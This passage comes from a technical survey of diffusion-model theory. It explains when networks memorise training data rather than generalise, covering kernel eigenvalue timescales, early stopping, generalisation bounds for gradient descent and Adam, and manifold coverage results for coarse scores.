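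In ordinary regression, each input appears with one noisy response. In denoising, the network sees the same clean point with many different noise vectors. Urfin and colleagues give each of the n clean points m noise vectors and find two groups of eigenvalues when n is much larger than d but still proportional to it:

- Eigenvalues of order nm/d belong to patterns that describe the whole data distribution, such as its directions of greatest variation.
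- Eigenvalues of order m belong to patterns that distinguish different noised versions of the same clean point. This group is absent if m = 1.

The ratio between the groups is n/d, so memorisation takes about n/d times as long as learning the overall shape of the distribution. With more data, the network also learns finer features before it memorises. For d = 100 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants, learning linear features takes one unit of time, learning quadratic features takes 100 and memorisation takes 1,000.

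In this theory, stopping early also reduces the error. If training continues to the end, the squared bias of the learned score doesn't shrink as n grows. With the best amount of regularisation, which has a similar effect to stopping at the best time, the squared bias falls like 1/n² and the variance like 1/n for a fixed dimension and noise level.

To test whether the slow patterns cause copying, Urfin and colleagues computed the matrix for face images and kept only its r largest eigenvalues. The resulting model generated new faces when r was small and reproduced training images when r was large. Copying began at a value of r proportional to n. They also trained an ordinary U-Net on 256 faces, with a penalty chosen to suppress the slow patterns. After 10,000 steps, none of its images were copies, compared with about half of those from an unpenalised network. The penalty did not increase the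 test loss.

The theorems cover only very wide networks at a single noise level, with noise vectors that stay fixed during training. They also predict d fast patterns, whereas the face images had about n. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) studies the same kind of network but averages exactly over the noise, and analyses the generated samples as well as the loss. The learned score is effectively a linear function plus a localised bump around each training point, much like the toy model.

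### Bounds for a particular training run

These studies explain when copying begins, but they don't bound the score error of a particular trained network. Dupuis and colleagues start from an exact formula for that error. By Vincent's identity, a network's expected loss is its score error plus a constant C. Applied to the training sample, the same identity makes its empirical loss equal to its squared distance from the empirical score, averaged over noised training points, plus another constant Ĉ. Subtracting the two equations gives

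score error = distance from the empirical score + (expected loss − empirical loss) + (Ĉ − C).

In the Gaussian example with 3,072 coordinates, C is about 152,000 and Ĉ is practically zero. For the empirical score, the first term is zero and the gap between expected and empirical loss is about 14 million. For the true score, the gap is close to zero, and the first term of about 152,000 cancels the last term of about −152,000.

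Dupuis and colleagues bound the gap using information about the training run. Their first bound applies to gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. Apart from a constant and a term for the failure probability, it is of order

sqrt(b · Σ h_k ‖g_k‖²/n),

where h_k is the size of step k, g_k is the gradient and b is larger when the added noise is smaller. The number of weights doesn't appear, although it can affect the gradients. A second bound applies to Adam, the usual optimiser for diffusion models. It is one of the shortest-tree bounds that Leroux and colleagues review, applied to the weights that Adam visits near the end of training.

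In experiments on a mixture of Gaussians, the gradient formula gave values of a higher order of magnitude than the actual gap, but the two rose and fell together. With Adam, gradient norms and tree lengths correlated well with the gap on small sets of butterfly and flower photographs, but the results for handwritten digits were less consistent. These quantities are useful for comparing training runs but don't guarantee a small gap. The experiments with Adam also leave out the information term that such bounds contain.

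The full bound on the score error is also loose because it replaces Ĉ − C, which is negative on average, with a nonnegative upper limit. In the Gaussian example, the bound would then be at least 152,000 even for the true score. So even a perfect bound on the gap would not make the full bound small in such cases.

*Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead bounds the expected generalisation gap using the stability of the learned score. The paper attributes this stability to the denoising loss itself, large steps in the sampler and the randomness of stochastic optimisation.

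### New samples from an inaccurate score

If training stops early, the network fits the empirical score less accurately, and it may not have learned the true score accurately either. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove that a coarse score can still generate good new samples if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface.

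Near the surface, the score at a small noise variance v is approximately

−(x − the nearest point on the surface)/v,

plus terms that stay bounded as v goes to zero. The large term pulls x toward the surface, while the smaller terms contain information about how the data are distributed along it. For example, let the data lie on a circle and let v = 0.01. A point 0.2 outside the circle feels an inward pull of about 20. If the log-density changes at rate 1 along the circle, the sideways part of the score is only about 1. A network that gets the sideways part wrong may put too many samples on one side of the circle, but the samples still lie close to it.

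Shen and colleagues measure success by *coverage*. A distribution covers the surface at scale δ if every region of radius δ on it receives at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The n training points leave gaps of size about n^(−1/k). Up to logarithms, the coarse score leads to a distribution very close to one with coverage at scale

n^(−β/(4k)),

where β is the smoothness of the surface. This scale is finer than the gaps if β is greater than 4. For k = 4, β = 8 and 10,000 training points, the gaps are about 0.1 wide and the coverage scale is 0.01, ignoring constants. The sampler must therefore generate points between the training data. The density along the surface need not be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the samples have the right proportions.

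The proof assumes accurate training at high noise levels and sufficient accuracy near every training point at low noise. It also requires a class of score functions that each pull points toward some smooth k-dimensional surface through the training data. The empirical score is outside this class because it pulls toward isolated points. Shen and colleagues thus exclude copying by restricting the shape of the functions, whereas the rate theorems restrict the number of weights. They don't prove that ordinary training leads a U-Net to a function of this shape, but in their experiments the learned score aligned with the direction toward the surface early in training, well before the networks began to copy.
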